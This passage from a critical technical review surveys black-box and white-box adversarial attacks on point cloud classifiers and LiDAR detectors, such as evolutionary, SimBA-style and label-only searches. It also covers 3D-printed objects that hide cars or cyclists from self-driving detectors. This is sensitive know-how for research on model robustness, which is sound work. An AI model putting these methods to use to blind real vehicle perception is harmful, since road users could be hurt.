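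The attack also moves points crudely. Each step changes every coordinate by a fixed amount ε, using only the sign of the gradient. For untargeted one-point attacks ε was 0.5, so the point could only move in multiples of 0.5 along each axis. If the cloud fits a sphere of radius one, 0.5 is a quarter of its width. The pseudocode also returns the last position after 500 steps, even if an earlier one was better, whereas DE always keeps its best candidate.

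The gradient attack's tuning probably contributed to the large gap on DGCNN. Zhao and colleagues chose its settings by testing it on PointNet with ModelNet10, then used the same settings for every other network and dataset.

These are weaknesses of one gradient attack, and a better one removes most of them. Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, also moved a single point using gradients, and succeeded on 98.7% of clouds against PointNet, 99.1% against PointNet++ and 90.9% against DGCNN. They made two important changes:

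- They chose the point with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one. This gives a better estimate of how much a point contributes overall than the slope at a single position does.
- They checked progress every 25 steps and added random noise to the point's position whenever the attack had stopped improving.

The second change gives a gradient attack some of DE's built-in ability to escape positions where every small step makes the attack worse.

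Tan and Kotthaus attacked only clouds that the network had classified correctly, whereas the nudge results appear to include some that were misclassified before the attack. This difference explains very little of the gap. PointNet probably classified about 90 of the 101 clouds correctly before the attack, and 63 were still correct after one-point DE, so the attack succeeded on about 30% of the clouds that were initially correct.

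So a harmful one-point move probably exists for nearly every cloud, and DE failed to find it in about two thirds of cases against PointNet. The two teams trained separate networks, and DE may have had a tighter distance limit, but the simplest explanation is that 1,100 queries with these settings weren't enough.

The single point often moves far from the original cloud. Against PointNet, it ended up about 0.85 from the nearest original point on average, in clouds where each axis runs from −1 to 1. The distance was 1.69 against DGCNN and 16.1 against PointNet++, about eight times the width of the object. A lone point that far out is easy to see and remove, and Zhao and colleagues tested a defence against their own attack by deleting the points farthest from the centre.

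### Newer attacks on few points

More recent work tries to move only a few points, and to move them less far. *Less Is More* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, December 2025) presents a white-box attack based on the idea that some points do more damage when they move together. Other sparse attacks usually assess each point separately, which misses these combinations.

To find them, the attack uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It describes how the effect of moving one point depends on the movement of the others. The attack works in three stages:

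1. Rank the points by the length of their gradients and keep the top 256 as candidates.
2. Add candidates to the set one at a time, accepting a point only if the loss, as a function of all the selected points' movements, stays convex (curved upwards in every direction) or very nearly so.
3. Optimise the movements of the selected points together, while penalising distance from the original cloud.

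The paper's definition of cooperation doesn't quite match this procedure. It requires a blend of movements to have a higher loss than the average of their separate losses, but convexity guarantees a lower one. The attacker is trying to minimise this loss, so the inequality is probably printed the wrong way round. Even with the inequality reversed, the blend would only have to do better than the average of the separate movements, which is a weaker property than doing better than their sum, as the text describes cooperation.

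The attack succeeded on every ModelNet40 cloud, moving an average of 34 points against PointNet and 62 against DGCNN. When limited to two points, it succeeded on 87.8% of clouds against PointNet, with an average l2 distance of 0.45. The one-point gradient attack of Zhao and colleagues had an average of 1.68. If the two teams scaled their clouds in the same way, a second point allowed a much smaller change and a far higher success rate.

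Tang and colleagues also tried the attack on physical objects. They restricted it to points close together, 3D-printed the altered region as a patch and attached it to a printed object. In the examples they show, PointNet misclassified the scans of the patched objects.

In *RDPA*, also from 2025, Shi, Chen and colleagues trained a network to produce the movements in one pass, so the attack doesn't have to optimise each cloud separately. The attack selects 36 points based on the geometry of their neighbourhoods, favouring those where the surface varies strongly. It takes 0.03 seconds per cloud, compared with about 12 seconds for the method of Tang and colleagues against PointNet, though the two teams used different hardware.

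The table collects these untargeted results on ModelNet40. The figures for *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* come from the comparison by Tang and colleagues. Where there are two point counts, the first is for PointNet and the second for DGCNN.

| Attack | Access | Points moved | PointNet | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, DE | Scores | 1 | 32.67% | 66.33% |
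| Zhao and colleagues, gradient | White-box | 1 | 25.00% | 36.54% |
| Tan and Kotthaus | White-box | 1 | 98.7% | 90.9% |
| Tang and colleagues | White-box | 2 | 87.8% | – |
| Zhao and colleagues, DE | Scores | 10 | 63.36% | 87.12% |
| Tang and colleagues | White-box | 10 | 98.7% | – |
| Shi and colleagues | White-box training | 36 | 93.5% | – |
| *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* | White-box | 36 / 138 | 89.4% | 73.6% |
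| Tang and colleagues | White-box | 34 / 62 | 100% | 100% |

Results differ on which network is more fragile. Zhao and colleagues found DGCNN easier to fool than PointNet with both one and 10 points, and attributed this to the way DGCNN gathers neighbours, which lets a disturbance spread. Where the table covers both networks for other teams' attacks, DGCNN was harder to fool or needed more points. The DGCNN that Zhao and colleagues trained may have been unusually sensitive to isolated points, or their attack may have moved points farther than the later attacks allow. We cannot tell without the distances for the evolved clouds.

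None of the newer attacks can directly replace DE when the attacker has only the classifier's scores. Tan and Kotthaus's attack requires gradients for every cloud, Tang and colleagues' attack requires second derivatives as well, and Shi and colleagues' attack requires a classifier to train against. Tang and colleagues list a black-box version as future work.

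## Evolving the whole cloud and LiDAR scans

Differential evolution moved a few points, often a long way. An attacker can instead move every point slightly, which leaves no stray point for a defender to remove. But this makes the search much larger, because a cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates to choose, compared with three for a single point.

### Searching 3,072 coordinates without gradients

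Suppose the attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε, and ε is small enough that the loss responds roughly linearly. If gⱼ is the slope of the loss along coordinate j and δⱼ is the change to that coordinate, the loss rises by

Σⱼ gⱼ δⱼ

The best attack sets every δⱼ to +ε or −ε, whichever matches the sign of gⱼ. A white-box attacker can get the signs from the gradient, but an attacker who sees only scores has to guess them.

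A single point has eight combinations of signs, and 32 random guesses include the best one 98.6% of the time. With 3,072 coordinates, the number of combinations rises to about 10⁹²⁵. If all the slopes are equally steep, the right and wrong guesses in a random combination nearly cancel out. The loss typically changes by about 1/√3,072, or 1/55, of the maximum possible change, and it falls half the time. The best of 32 guesses raises the loss by about 4% of that maximum.

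Evolution improves on this by keeping the best guesses and altering them, so that small gains add up over generations. PointNet also makes the search easier, because very small movements of non-critical points have no effect. Dovrat and colleagues found 429 critical points in an average cloud, so only 1,287 coordinates matter, and the best of 32 guesses achieves about 6%.

### Evolution against adversarially trained PointNets

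In *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) tried this kind of search on PointNets they had trained on attacked clouds, a defence called adversarial training. The coordinates of their ModelNet40 clouds run from −1 to 1, and the attack may change each one by at most 0.05, so a point can move at most 0.05 × √3, or about 0.087.

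The attack works as follows:

1. Draw 32 sets of displacements from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each set covers the whole cloud.
2. Apply each set to the cloud, query the classifier and calculate the loss.
3. Keep the four sets with the highest loss and discard the rest.
4. Produce new candidates from the survivors and repeat, for up to 2,000 generations.

A standard deviation of 1 is 20 times the cap of 0.05. If the program clips the displacements to the cap, about 96% of the coordinates in the first generation move by exactly 0.05 in either direction, so the search starts from random combinations of signs.

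The description omits how the survivors produce new candidates. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), which has an author in common, describes an earlier attack that adds fresh Gaussian noise to the survivors. If that noise again had a standard deviation of 1, a coordinate at the cap would keep its sign only 52% of the time. The new candidates would inherit almost nothing, and evolution would be little better than random guessing.

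As with the nudge attack, the name "decision-based" that Sun and colleagues give this search is misleading, because it needs scores.

They compared it with two attacks that use queries to estimate the gradient and then follow it. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) picks a random direction v, with every entry +1 or −1, and queries the cloud shifted slightly each way along it. The difference between the two losses gives the slope along v:

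ĝ = v · [L(x + cv) − L(x − cv)] / 2c

Here c is the size of the shift, and averaging over several directions makes the estimate less noisy. NES (natural evolution strategies) draws directions from a Gaussian and averages them, giving more weight to those that lead to a higher loss. Despite its name, NES as used here keeps one cloud and moves it along the estimated gradient instead of maintaining a pool of competing candidates.

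The experiment also tested different ways of pooling the points' features. DeepSym, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, sorts all the values of each feature instead of taking the maximum, then feeds the sorted list to a small trained network, so the result can depend on every point.

The table shows accuracy under attack. FSPool and SoftPool are earlier pooling methods that also sort the features. The white-box attack takes 200 gradient steps.

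| Pooling | White-box | SPSA | NES | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 24.3% | 69.2% | 67.1% | 53.4% |
| Sum | 33.5% | 65.3% | 62.3% | 52.7% |
| FSPool | 45.4% | 72.8% | 71.9% | 69.9% |
| SoftPool | 47.6% | 69.2% | 68.5% | 70.0% |
| DeepSym | 52.5% | 72.4% | 72.1% | 73.1% |

With max pooling, evolution reduced accuracy far more than either gradient estimator, though far less than the white-box attack. With DeepSym, the three black-box attacks were about equally weak. DeepSym's use of every point can't fully explain this, because sum pooling also uses every point, and evolution reduced its accuracy to 52.7%.

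Some of the errors would occur without any attack. In the paper's main experiment, PointNet classified 80.5% of unaltered clouds correctly with max pooling and 82.7% with DeepSym. If the black-box tests used the same networks, evolutionary search caused PointNet to misclassify about a third of the clouds it had classified correctly with max pooling, and about one in nine with DeepSym.

But the tests may have used other networks. Sun and colleagues also trained a more robust set, using 20-step attacks during training instead of 7-step ones. A similar 200-step white-box attack left DeepSym at 33.6% in the main experiment and 47.0% in the more robust set. The 52.5% in the table is closer to the 47.0%.

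### A mismatch in the query budgets

Because the paper gives two different budgets for evolution, the experiment doesn't show that evolution uses queries more efficiently than SPSA or NES when the target has max pooling.

The limit in the main text is 2,000 queries for each adversarial example. In the appendix, SPSA and NES have the same limit, with 32 samples for each gradient estimate, but evolution has 2,000 *generations* of 32 candidates. That is up to 64,000 queries, or about 56,000 if the attacker stores the survivors' scores instead of querying them again. On this reading, evolution could use about 30 times as many queries as either of the other attacks. At the 2.21 milliseconds that Sun and colleagues measured for PointNet, 64,000 queries would take about 2.4 minutes per object.

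If the main text is right, evolution had only about 62 generations, and its lead on max pooling would be impressive. If the appendix is right, evolution had far more queries than the other attacks, which could explain its whole lead, and it still did slightly worse than they did on DeepSym. Plotting accuracy against the number of queries for all three attacks would make the comparison fair.

### Smaller changes and smaller searches

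A fixed cap such as 0.05 doesn't reward the attacker for moving points less than the cap allows. In *Generating Adversarial Examples for 3D Point Clouds Using Evolutionary Algorithms*, Takahashi, Zhang and Yu (2024) make the size of the change part of the search. Their attack on ModelNet40 classifiers, presented at the SCIS and ISIS conference, randomly raises or lowers the number of points it alters, then uses evolution to adjust how far those points move. They report a higher success rate than other classic algorithms.

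A second version optimises the size of the change and the effectiveness of the attack together. Multi-objective searches like this usually score the two goals separately and discard a candidate only if another is at least as good on both and better on at least one. Suppose candidate A has an l2 distance of 0.5 and leaves the true class at a probability of 0.40, B has 0.8 and 0.10, and C has 0.9 and 0.30. B is better than C on both goals, so the search discards C. It keeps A and B because A has the smaller change and B is more effective. At the end, the attacker can choose the smallest change that still flips the label.

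Multi-objective evolution also works against LiDAR segmentation networks, which label every point in a scan instead of naming a single object. On KITTI scans, attacks confined to a chosen volume were more effective and used smaller perturbations than attacks that altered arbitrary points. This is probably because there are fewer coordinates to search, and because nearby points affect many of the same features, so changes to them can reinforce each other.

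Square Attack, which Gkillas and colleagues include in their toolkit, simplifies the search in a similar way. It keeps one candidate and tries random changes to square blocks of a range image, a picture of the scan in which each pixel corresponds to one laser direction. The measure of success is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class, averaged over the classes. With 1,000 queries, Square Attack reduced the mIoU of the LENet network from 64.7% to 19.5%. A 40-step gradient attack with the same cap left it at 38.3%. A white-box attacker could also have run Square Attack, so the gradient attack was evidently far from the strongest possible.

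### Evolving objects for LiDAR detectors

A LiDAR point exists only where a laser beam hits a surface. An attacker on the road therefore can't choose 3,072 coordinates freely, and usually changes the shape of an object instead. Moving one corner of the object shifts every point on the adjoining faces.

Cao and colleagues evolved such shapes to avoid detection by Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform. The attack starts from a cube, makes 500 candidates by adding Gaussian noise to the vertices of the object's surface mesh, simulates a scan of each one and keeps the best five. Apollo counts the points in each cell and takes their maximum height. These steps block ordinary gradients, so the white-box version of the attack had to replace them with smooth approximations. The evolutionary version doesn't need gradients, but its fitness function uses the confidence that the network assigns to each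 cell before Apollo groups the cells into objects, so an attacker who sees only the final detections couldn't compute it.

The evolved objects escaped detection in 28 of 45 combinations of position and orientation when they were 50 cm wide, and in 16 of 45 at 75 cm. The white-box attack succeeded in 32 at 50 cm and 23 at 75 cm. With so few cases, chance could explain the difference between the attacks at either size. The white-box shapes were smoother, and Cao and colleagues report road tests only for those.

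*Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) applies a similar idea to an object meant to hide a whole car when placed on its roof. The object has 162 corners, so the search covers 486 coordinates plus a sideways shift of up to 10 cm. The object can't shift vertically because it would sink into the roof or float above it.

The black-box version has a pool of 16 candidates and rates each one by averaging over 100 queries, so each generation takes 1,600 queries. That is a lot of queries, but the attacker is designing one object to work on many cars. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, reports an 80% success rate for the white-box and black-box methods together. The survey also describes a genetic algorithm that evolves objects to place beside the road. Its designers tested 3D-printed versions of these objects.

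### LiDAttack

*LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) adds a small object near a car, pedestrian or cyclist so that the detector misses or misclassifies the target. Its search combines a genetic algorithm with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum.

Each of the 20 candidates consists of 5 to 40 added points. The program builds a solid object from the points and simulates a scan of it, so the detector receives only points that a laser could produce. Let S be the detector's confidence, d₁ the distance from the added points to the target, and d₂ the distance between the added points. The fitness is then

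- 1 − S while the detector still recognises the target
- (1 − S) + α/(1 + d₁) + β/(1 + d₂) once it misses the target
- S + α/(1 + d₁) + β/(1 + d₂) if it reports the wrong class

The weights α and β can differ between the last two cases. The search does not use distance until the attack works, then moves the points closer to the target and to each other.

Fitter candidates are more likely to become parents. According to the paper's text, each coordinate is a string of 32 bits, and the algorithm swaps sections of the parents' strings and flips some of the bits. This is risky because flipping one bit of a number's exponent can turn 0.15 into about 5 × 10³⁷. The pseudocode avoids this problem by taking weighted averages of the parents instead.

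The annealing step has a more serious problem, because the printed rule always accepts a worse candidate and only sometimes accepts a better one. The usual rule always accepts an improvement and accepts a fall in fitness with probability e^(−fall/temperature), so the search becomes more selective as the temperature drops. The printed rule may be a misprint, but the temperatures are also strange, running from 300 down to 1.4 when confidence lies between 0 and 1. Even with the usual rule, the search would accept a fall of 0.5 in 99.8% of cases at the start and 70% at the end, so it would reject few worse candidates.

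Chen and colleagues allow 1,000 generations, or 20,000 queries, not counting annealing. Annealing lowers the temperature by 2% at each step and takes 266 steps. If the attack anneals every candidate in every generation, as the text seems to describe, the limit rises to about 5.3 million queries.

The table shows success rates for KITTI cars in the "easy" category, which are fully visible and have the most points.

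| Points added | PointRCNN | PointPillars | PV-RCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 44% | 23% |
| 10 | 83% | 82% | 55% |
| 20 | 90% | 93% | 64% |
| 40 | 98% | 99% | 80% |

Success rates were higher for objects that were partly hidden and had fewer points of their own. Without an attack, the detectors misidentified 7% to 13% of "hard" objects and 1% to 5% of "easy" ones, which may account for a small part of the difference.

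For the physical tests, Chen and colleagues printed objects that fit in a cube 20 cm wide. Indoors, the printed object caused errors in 90% of tests against PointRCNN and PointPillars and 75% against PV-RCNN++. A flowerpot and an ordinary box of similar size caused errors in at most 15%, which is good evidence that the shape matters. But all nine rates are multiples of 5%, so there may have been only 20 tests of each object.

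Outdoors, the attack on a cyclist 6.7 metres away succeeded more than 85% of the time when the distance varied by up to about half a metre, and more than 80% of the time when the angle varied by up to 6 degrees. It succeeded much less often at larger angles, which is a serious limitation because a passing car would scan the object from a wide range of angles.

### Later tests of LiDAttack

Two 2026 papers retested LiDAttack and got very different results. Both measure mean average precision (mAP) or its single-class equivalent. This score rises when a detector finds more of the real objects and makes fewer false detections.

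Gkillas and colleagues tested a version of the attack that could add 20 points within half a metre of the target's bounding box, using at most 1,000 queries per target. On KITTI, it cut the mAP of SECOND, a voxel-based detector, by about a quarter, from 70.43 to 52.51. This version had a twentieth of the original's query budget even without annealing, but it could put points farther from the target.

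In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) found that LiDAttack had almost no effect. It was the weakest of the five attacks they ran on four detectors with the nuScenes and Waymo driving datasets, typically reducing precision by less than 2.6%. PointPillars lost 0.0% of its precision on nuScenes cars. Chen and colleagues had reported success rates of 86% to 99% for the same detector, dataset and type of object after adding just 10 points.

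The gap may exist because the later version had a much smaller search budget or tighter limits on where it could put points, or because the original results depend on setup details that the later team didn't reproduce. A different measure of success can't explain a gap this large if both teams attacked every car.

Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks and can't easily be fooled by a "universal noise pattern". But LiDAttack searches for a new set of points for each target, so its noise isn't universal. One weak result from one black-box attack is also little evidence of robustness to others, especially when Gkillas and colleagues got a much larger effect from a similar search.

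## Point-by-point and label-only searches

Evolutionary search tests many candidates and discards most of them. A simpler search keeps one cloud, changes one part of it at a time and never undoes a change it has accepted. An attacker who sees scores can fool PointNet this way in about 30 queries, so evolution and point dropping should be judged against it. An attacker who sees only labels can't search this way and has to start from a cloud the classifier already gets wrong.

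### SimBA

Researchers designed SimBA (short for "simple black-box attack") for images in 2019. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, adapted it to point clouds as a baseline for their own attack. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, and SimBA goes through them in random order:

1. Add a fixed step ε to the coordinate and query the classifier. If the probability of the true class falls, keep the change.
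2. If it doesn't fall, subtract ε from the original value instead and query again. Keep this change if the probability falls, and otherwise restore the original value.

The attack stops as soon as the label changes. Suppose the true class starts with a probability of 0.80. Adding ε to one point's x coordinate raises it to 0.83, so the attacker tries subtracting ε instead, which lowers it to 0.74, and keeps that change. Adding ε to another point's z coordinate then lowers it to 0.70, so the attacker keeps that change too. These three queries have lowered the probability by 0.10.

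If the probability changed in proportion to each step, exactly one of the two directions would always help, so SimBA would need 1.5 queries per coordinate on average and could set about 21 coordinates correctly in 32 queries. If every coordinate were also capped at the same small change and all slopes were equal, those 21 coordinates would produce less than 1% of the largest possible effect on the loss, while the best of 32 random clouds would produce about 4%. SimBA's low query counts therefore come from its large steps, which let changes to a few coordinates produce most of the attack's effect.

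### Moving points along the surface

Huang and colleagues reduced the search from 3,072 coordinates to 1,024 points, each moved along a single line. They used a surrogate model to choose each point's line and the order in which to try the points.

For each point, the attacker approximates the surrounding surface by fitting a tangent plane to the point's nearest neighbours. The attacker then rotates the axes so that the first two lie in this plane and the third is perpendicular to it, and computes the gradient of a loss on the surrogate. The loss is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, or zero if that difference is negative.

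If the gradient in the rotated axes is (g₁, g₂, g₃), the attacker ignores g₃, because moving in that direction would take the point off the surface. Moving within the plane at an angle θ changes the loss at the rate

g₁ cos θ + g₂ sin θ ≤ √(g₁² + g₂²)

The right-hand side is the point's sensitivity, and the rate equals it when the movement lines up with (g₁, g₂). For example, a point with gradient (3, 4, 12) has a sensitivity of 5 and one with gradient (6, 0, 1) has a sensitivity of 6, so the second ranks higher even though the first has a gradient more than twice as long.

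The attacker now goes through the points in order of sensitivity and treats each as SimBA treats a coordinate, trying a step of length ε one way along the line and then the other. The attacker must try both directions because the target's gradient may have the opposite sign to the surrogate's. Each point needs at most two queries, so the whole cloud needs at most 2,048, plus one for the original scores.

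At this stage, the printed algorithm tries the second direction even when the first has worked, which only moves the point back to where it started and wastes a query. It also returns the last cloud it tried, so if the first direction changes the label, the output is the earlier cloud with the correct label. Stopping after the first successful direction fixes both problems.

The ranking is useful only if different networks are sensitive to the same points. Huang and colleagues compared the most sensitive 30% of points in PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and CurveNet, a more recent classifier. They report that two networks shared 75.8% of these points on average and three shared 40.3%, compared with 30% and 9% for random choices. These figures are inconsistent, because if two networks each share 75.8% of a third network's points, all three must share at least 51.6%. The overlap is probably real,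 since the attack works better with the ranking, but its size is uncertain.

### Success and queries at a step size of 0.32

The table gives the success rate and mean number of queries on ModelNet40, with DGCNN as the surrogate. SimBA+ is a version of SimBA that uses a surrogate's gradient to narrow the choice of coordinates. PAConv and SimpleView are more recent classifiers.

| Target | SimBA | SimBA+ | Shape-invariant attack |
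|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 94.9%, 683.8 queries | 95.5%, 603.4 | 95.8%, 417.0 |
| SimpleView | 100%, 119.5 | 100%, 115.8 | 100%, 101.6 |
| CurveNet | 100%, 114.5 | 100%, 98.9 | 99.9%, 81.5 |
| PAConv | 100%, 73.2 | 100%, 67.4 | 100%, 53.9 |
| PointNet | – | – | 99.9%, 29.9 |

The shape-invariant attack needed the fewest queries in every comparison, but plain SimBA also needed few. Most of the reduction in queries compared with evolutionary search therefore comes from keeping each useful change immediately and taking large steps. The surrogate reduces the number further, but by less.

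The gap on PointNet++ may also be misleading because the averages probably include failed attacks. In tests on defended models, the average query count rises almost in step with the failure rate. A failed shape-invariant attack goes through every point and uses about 2,048 queries, so a 4.2% failure rate would account for 86 of its average of 417 queries. SimBA has three times as many coordinates to try, so its failures could take up to 6,144 queries each and account for 313 of its average of 683.8. Successful attacks would then average about 345 queries for the shape-invariant attack and 390 for SimBA, a saving of 12% instead of 39%. If SimBA had a lower query limit, the true saving would be larger than 12%. On the three networks where nearly every attack succeeded, the saving was between 15% and 29%.

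Replacing DGCNN with PointNet as the surrogate raised the number of queries by only 3% to 6%, and success rates stayed above 98%. A poor surrogate gives the attacker a worse order and worse directions, but the attacker still uses the target's scores to decide which changes to keep.

Huang and colleagues scaled each cloud to a unit cube, so if the cube's sides have length one, a step of 0.32 covers about a third of its width. They tested steps from 0.08 to 0.32 and found that larger steps needed far fewer queries but changed the cloud more. The query counts in the table are for steps of 0.32, so they are the most favourable ones.

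With steps of this size, the name "shape-invariant" also overstates how well the shape is preserved. A point that moves along a tangent plane stays on the surface only where the surface is flat. If a point on a chair leg of radius 0.05 moves 0.32 across the leg, it ends up 0.27 from the leg's surface. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem with curved surfaces and suggest smaller steps and more iterations, which would take more queries.

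The shape-invariant attack needs to move few points. *3DHacker* reports a mean l2 distance of 0.94 for it on PointNet. Each accepted step adds 0.32² to the squared distance, so this corresponds to about nine moved points, assuming the comparison used the same step size.

### Why the dropping-based ranking did worse

Huang and colleagues also tried ranking the points with the gradient saliency map of Zheng and colleagues, which estimates the effect of deleting each point. On PointNet++, the success rate fell from 95.8% to 92.6%, and the mean number of queries rose from 417.0 to 987.9, which is more than SimBA needed with a random order.

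They explain that deleting a point is like moving it a long way, whereas their attack depends on the effect of moving it slightly. This can't be the whole reason, because a movement of 0.32 is not small.

Direction probably matters more. The saliency map measures how the loss changes as a point moves towards the centre of the cloud. On a rounded object, that direction is nearly perpendicular to the surface, and the attack doesn't allow perpendicular movement. A point with gradient (0.1, 0, 5) in the rotated axes could have a very high saliency score but a sensitivity of only 0.1. The score also gives extra weight to outlying points, but a point's distance from the centre is weak evidence that sliding it sideways will help.

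### The claim to be first

Huang and colleagues' method was not the first query-based black-box attack on point cloud recognition, although they describe it as the first to the best of their knowledge. The black-box form of ISO (2019) and the nudge attack (2020) had already used a classifier's scores to guide a search. Their paper cites neither, though it does cite the 2020 paper by Sun and colleagues, which tested three query-based attacks on PointNet.

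It is easier to defend the narrower claim that none of those attacks used a surrogate to decide which point to try first or reported an average as low as 29.9 queries. ISO's black-box form uses about a thousand queries on its first ranking alone, and the shape-invariant attack usually finishes in fewer.

### Starting from a wrong label

SimBA needs scores to tell whether a change has helped, but *3DHacker* uses only labels. It starts with a cloud on the wrong side of the decision boundary, meaning one that the classifier mislabels, and makes it more like the original.

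Attacks on images do this by blending two pictures pixel by pixel. Blending unordered point clouds coordinate by coordinate doesn't work well, because it may average a point on an aeroplane's wing with one on a chair leg, producing a point that belongs to neither object.

*3DHacker* blends frequencies instead. It links each point to its 10 nearest neighbours and applies a graph Fourier transform, which describes the coordinates as a sum of patterns over the linked points. Smooth patterns, the low frequencies, carry the overall shape, and rapidly varying ones carry the fine detail. The attack then mixes the original with a donor cloud from another class:

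low frequencies = 0.85 × original + 0.15 × donor

high frequencies = 0.20 × original + 0.80 × donor

Reversing the transform gives a cloud with roughly the original's shape and mostly the donor's detail. The attacker repeats this with several donors, discards any mixture that still gets the correct label or has a point too far from the original, and keeps the least distorted of the rest.

The boundary between low and high frequencies is uncertain. The paper sets it at the lowest 32 frequencies, which it says hold almost 90% of the signal's energy. Liu and colleagues, whose team includes designers of the original attack, cite the same earlier work as finding almost 90% in the lowest 400.

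### Walking along the boundary

The chosen mixture is usually further from the original than it needs to be, so the attacker uses binary search to find the boundary between them. The first query tests the cloud halfway between the original and the mixture, and each query halves the remaining gap. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two clouds.

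The boundary curves, so another point on it may be closer to the original. To look for one, *3DHacker* adds 50 small random shifts vᵢ to the current cloud P and records the label each time. Let φ be +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. The estimated direction into the wrong-label region is

d = (1/50) Σᵢ φ(P + vᵢ) vᵢ

Shifts that keep the label wrong pull d towards them, and shifts that restore the correct label push it away. The attacker moves the cloud along d, then uses another binary search to return to the boundary on a line towards the original. The standard attack runs 200 of these rounds. When a round makes no progress, the attacker applies the same procedure to the frequencies instead of the coordinates, which can get the cloud moving again.

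Fifty one-bit answers give very little information about 3,072 coordinates. If the boundary were flat, the estimated direction would typically be about 84 degrees from the true one, compared with about 90 for a random guess. Label-only attacks therefore take many rounds.

The frequency methods seem to help. On PointNet, the final l2 distance was 0.86 when the attack started with frequency mixing and 1.44 when it started with coordinate mixing. Starting with random noise, added until the label changed, was not much worse than frequency mixing by this measure, at 0.97. The walk mattered more, since using only coordinates in it raised the distance to 1.58 and using only frequencies raised it to 3.17.

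### Query budgets and distortion

*3DHacker* succeeded on all 250 clouds in its main test, 25 from each of 10 ModelNet40 classes. This 100% success rate means less than it would for SimBA, because the attack starts with a cloud that is already misclassified and keeps it misclassified throughout. The more important measure is how close the final cloud is to the original after a given number of queries.

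The paper doesn't report that number, but its settings imply 10,000 queries for estimating directions, plus those for the binary searches. Using 10 random shifts instead of 50 would cut the 10,000 to 2,000. In the paper's test, this raised the Hausdorff distance on PointNet by 21% and the l2 distance by 60%, which may be acceptable to an attacker who can make only a limited number of queries.

Liu and colleagues made two main changes to reduce queries and distortion. First, they learned the mixing weights in advance. They trained a small network to distinguish genuine clouds from mixtures, then chose weights for each class so that the network would classify the mixtures as genuine. This needs example clouds but no queries to the target classifier.

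Second, they search along a semicircle instead of a straight line, with the original at one end and the current boundary cloud at the other. If the two clouds are a distance D apart, a point on the semicircle at an angle ψ from the line joining them is D cos ψ from the original. Turning by 30 degrees cuts the distance by 13%, and turning by 60 degrees halves it. The attacker uses binary search to find the largest angle at which the label is still wrong, so every accepted move reduces the distance.

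They report an average of 2,405 queries on PointNet, 2,660 on DGCNN and 2,800 on PointNet++, with 100% success on each. Finding the boundary took 124 to 156 of these queries. The attack on PointNet took 13,392 queries with the older straight-line search. The next table shows how the results on PointNet depend on the budget.

| Queries | Success rate | Hausdorff distance | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
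| 500 | 82.4% | 0.0354 | 0.0058 |
| 1,000 | 94.2% | 0.0216 | 0.0024 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 2,405 | 100% | 0.0123 | 0.0011 |
| 4,000 | 100% | 0.0105 | 0.0009 |

Queries beyond about 2,000 mainly make the change to the cloud smaller. Nearly a fifth of attacks fail with 500 queries, which is odd because finding a wrong label takes 124 on average. Perhaps an attack counts as a success only if the altered cloud is close enough to the original, but the paper doesn't define success that way.

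The query totals also conflict with the stated settings. The attack runs for 100 rounds and is supposed to use 30√t queries to estimate the direction in round t. That adds up to about 20,100 queries, more than eight times the reported 2,405. Either the formula or the count must be wrong, so the reported total is best treated as provisional.

The main comparison of distortion is as follows.

| Attack | Access | PointNet: Hausdorff, l2 | PointNet++: Hausdorff, l2 |
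|---|---|---|---|
| Shape-invariant | Scores and a surrogate | 0.0431, 0.94 | 0.0444, 1.09 |
| *3DHacker* | Labels | 0.0136, 0.86 | 0.0245, 0.93 |
| Liu and colleagues | Labels | 0.0123, 0.81 | 0.0209, 0.89 |

The label-only attacks spread the change over the whole cloud, while the shape-invariant attack moves a few points a long way. As a result, the label-only attacks have much smaller Hausdorff distances, but the shape-invariant attack has a lower Chamfer distance, 0.0003 on PointNet compared with 0.0017 for *3DHacker*.

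I would not put much weight on the Chamfer figures, though.

Under Liu and colleagues' definitions, the Chamfer distance can't exceed the squared l2 distance divided by the number of points. The Chamfer distance they report for 3DHacker on PointNet is more than twice that limit, which is about 0.0007. A few heavily altered clouds could distort the averages enough to explain this, but hardly enough to explain the entry for PGD, a standard gradient attack, which is about 250 times its limit.

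Liu and colleagues describe their attack as targeted, but they compare it with distances from the earlier paper, where any wrong label counted as a success. If their attack must reach a chosen class, its task is harder and the comparison understates its improvement.

Label-only search also works beyond classification. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Liu and Hu used it to design an object that misleads systems for locating things in a room, with 50 rounds and 100 queries per direction estimate.

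### Doing most of the work on a surrogate

An attacker can reduce queries further by preparing a nearly finished adversarial cloud before querying the target. A 2025 attack does this by combining SimBA with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a cloud and reconstructs it. The autoencoder makes small changes across the whole object to fool a surrogate. The attack then moves the most sensitive points, which it chooses using surface curvature and gradients averaged along a path. It reportedly needed 7.84 queries on average.

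This figure isn't comparable with the 29.9 above. The attack succeeded on PointNet++ 79.57% of the time, so about one attempt in five failed. If each failure had used even 100 queries, failures alone would have brought the average to about 20. So if the average covers this target, it must either leave out failures or come from a search that stops very early. The average also leaves out the work done on other networks. The attack checks its clouds against a second "test" classifier as well as the surrogate, and it isn't clear whether that classifier is ever the target. In its favour, the attack caps each point's movement at 0.07, much less than a step of 0.32.

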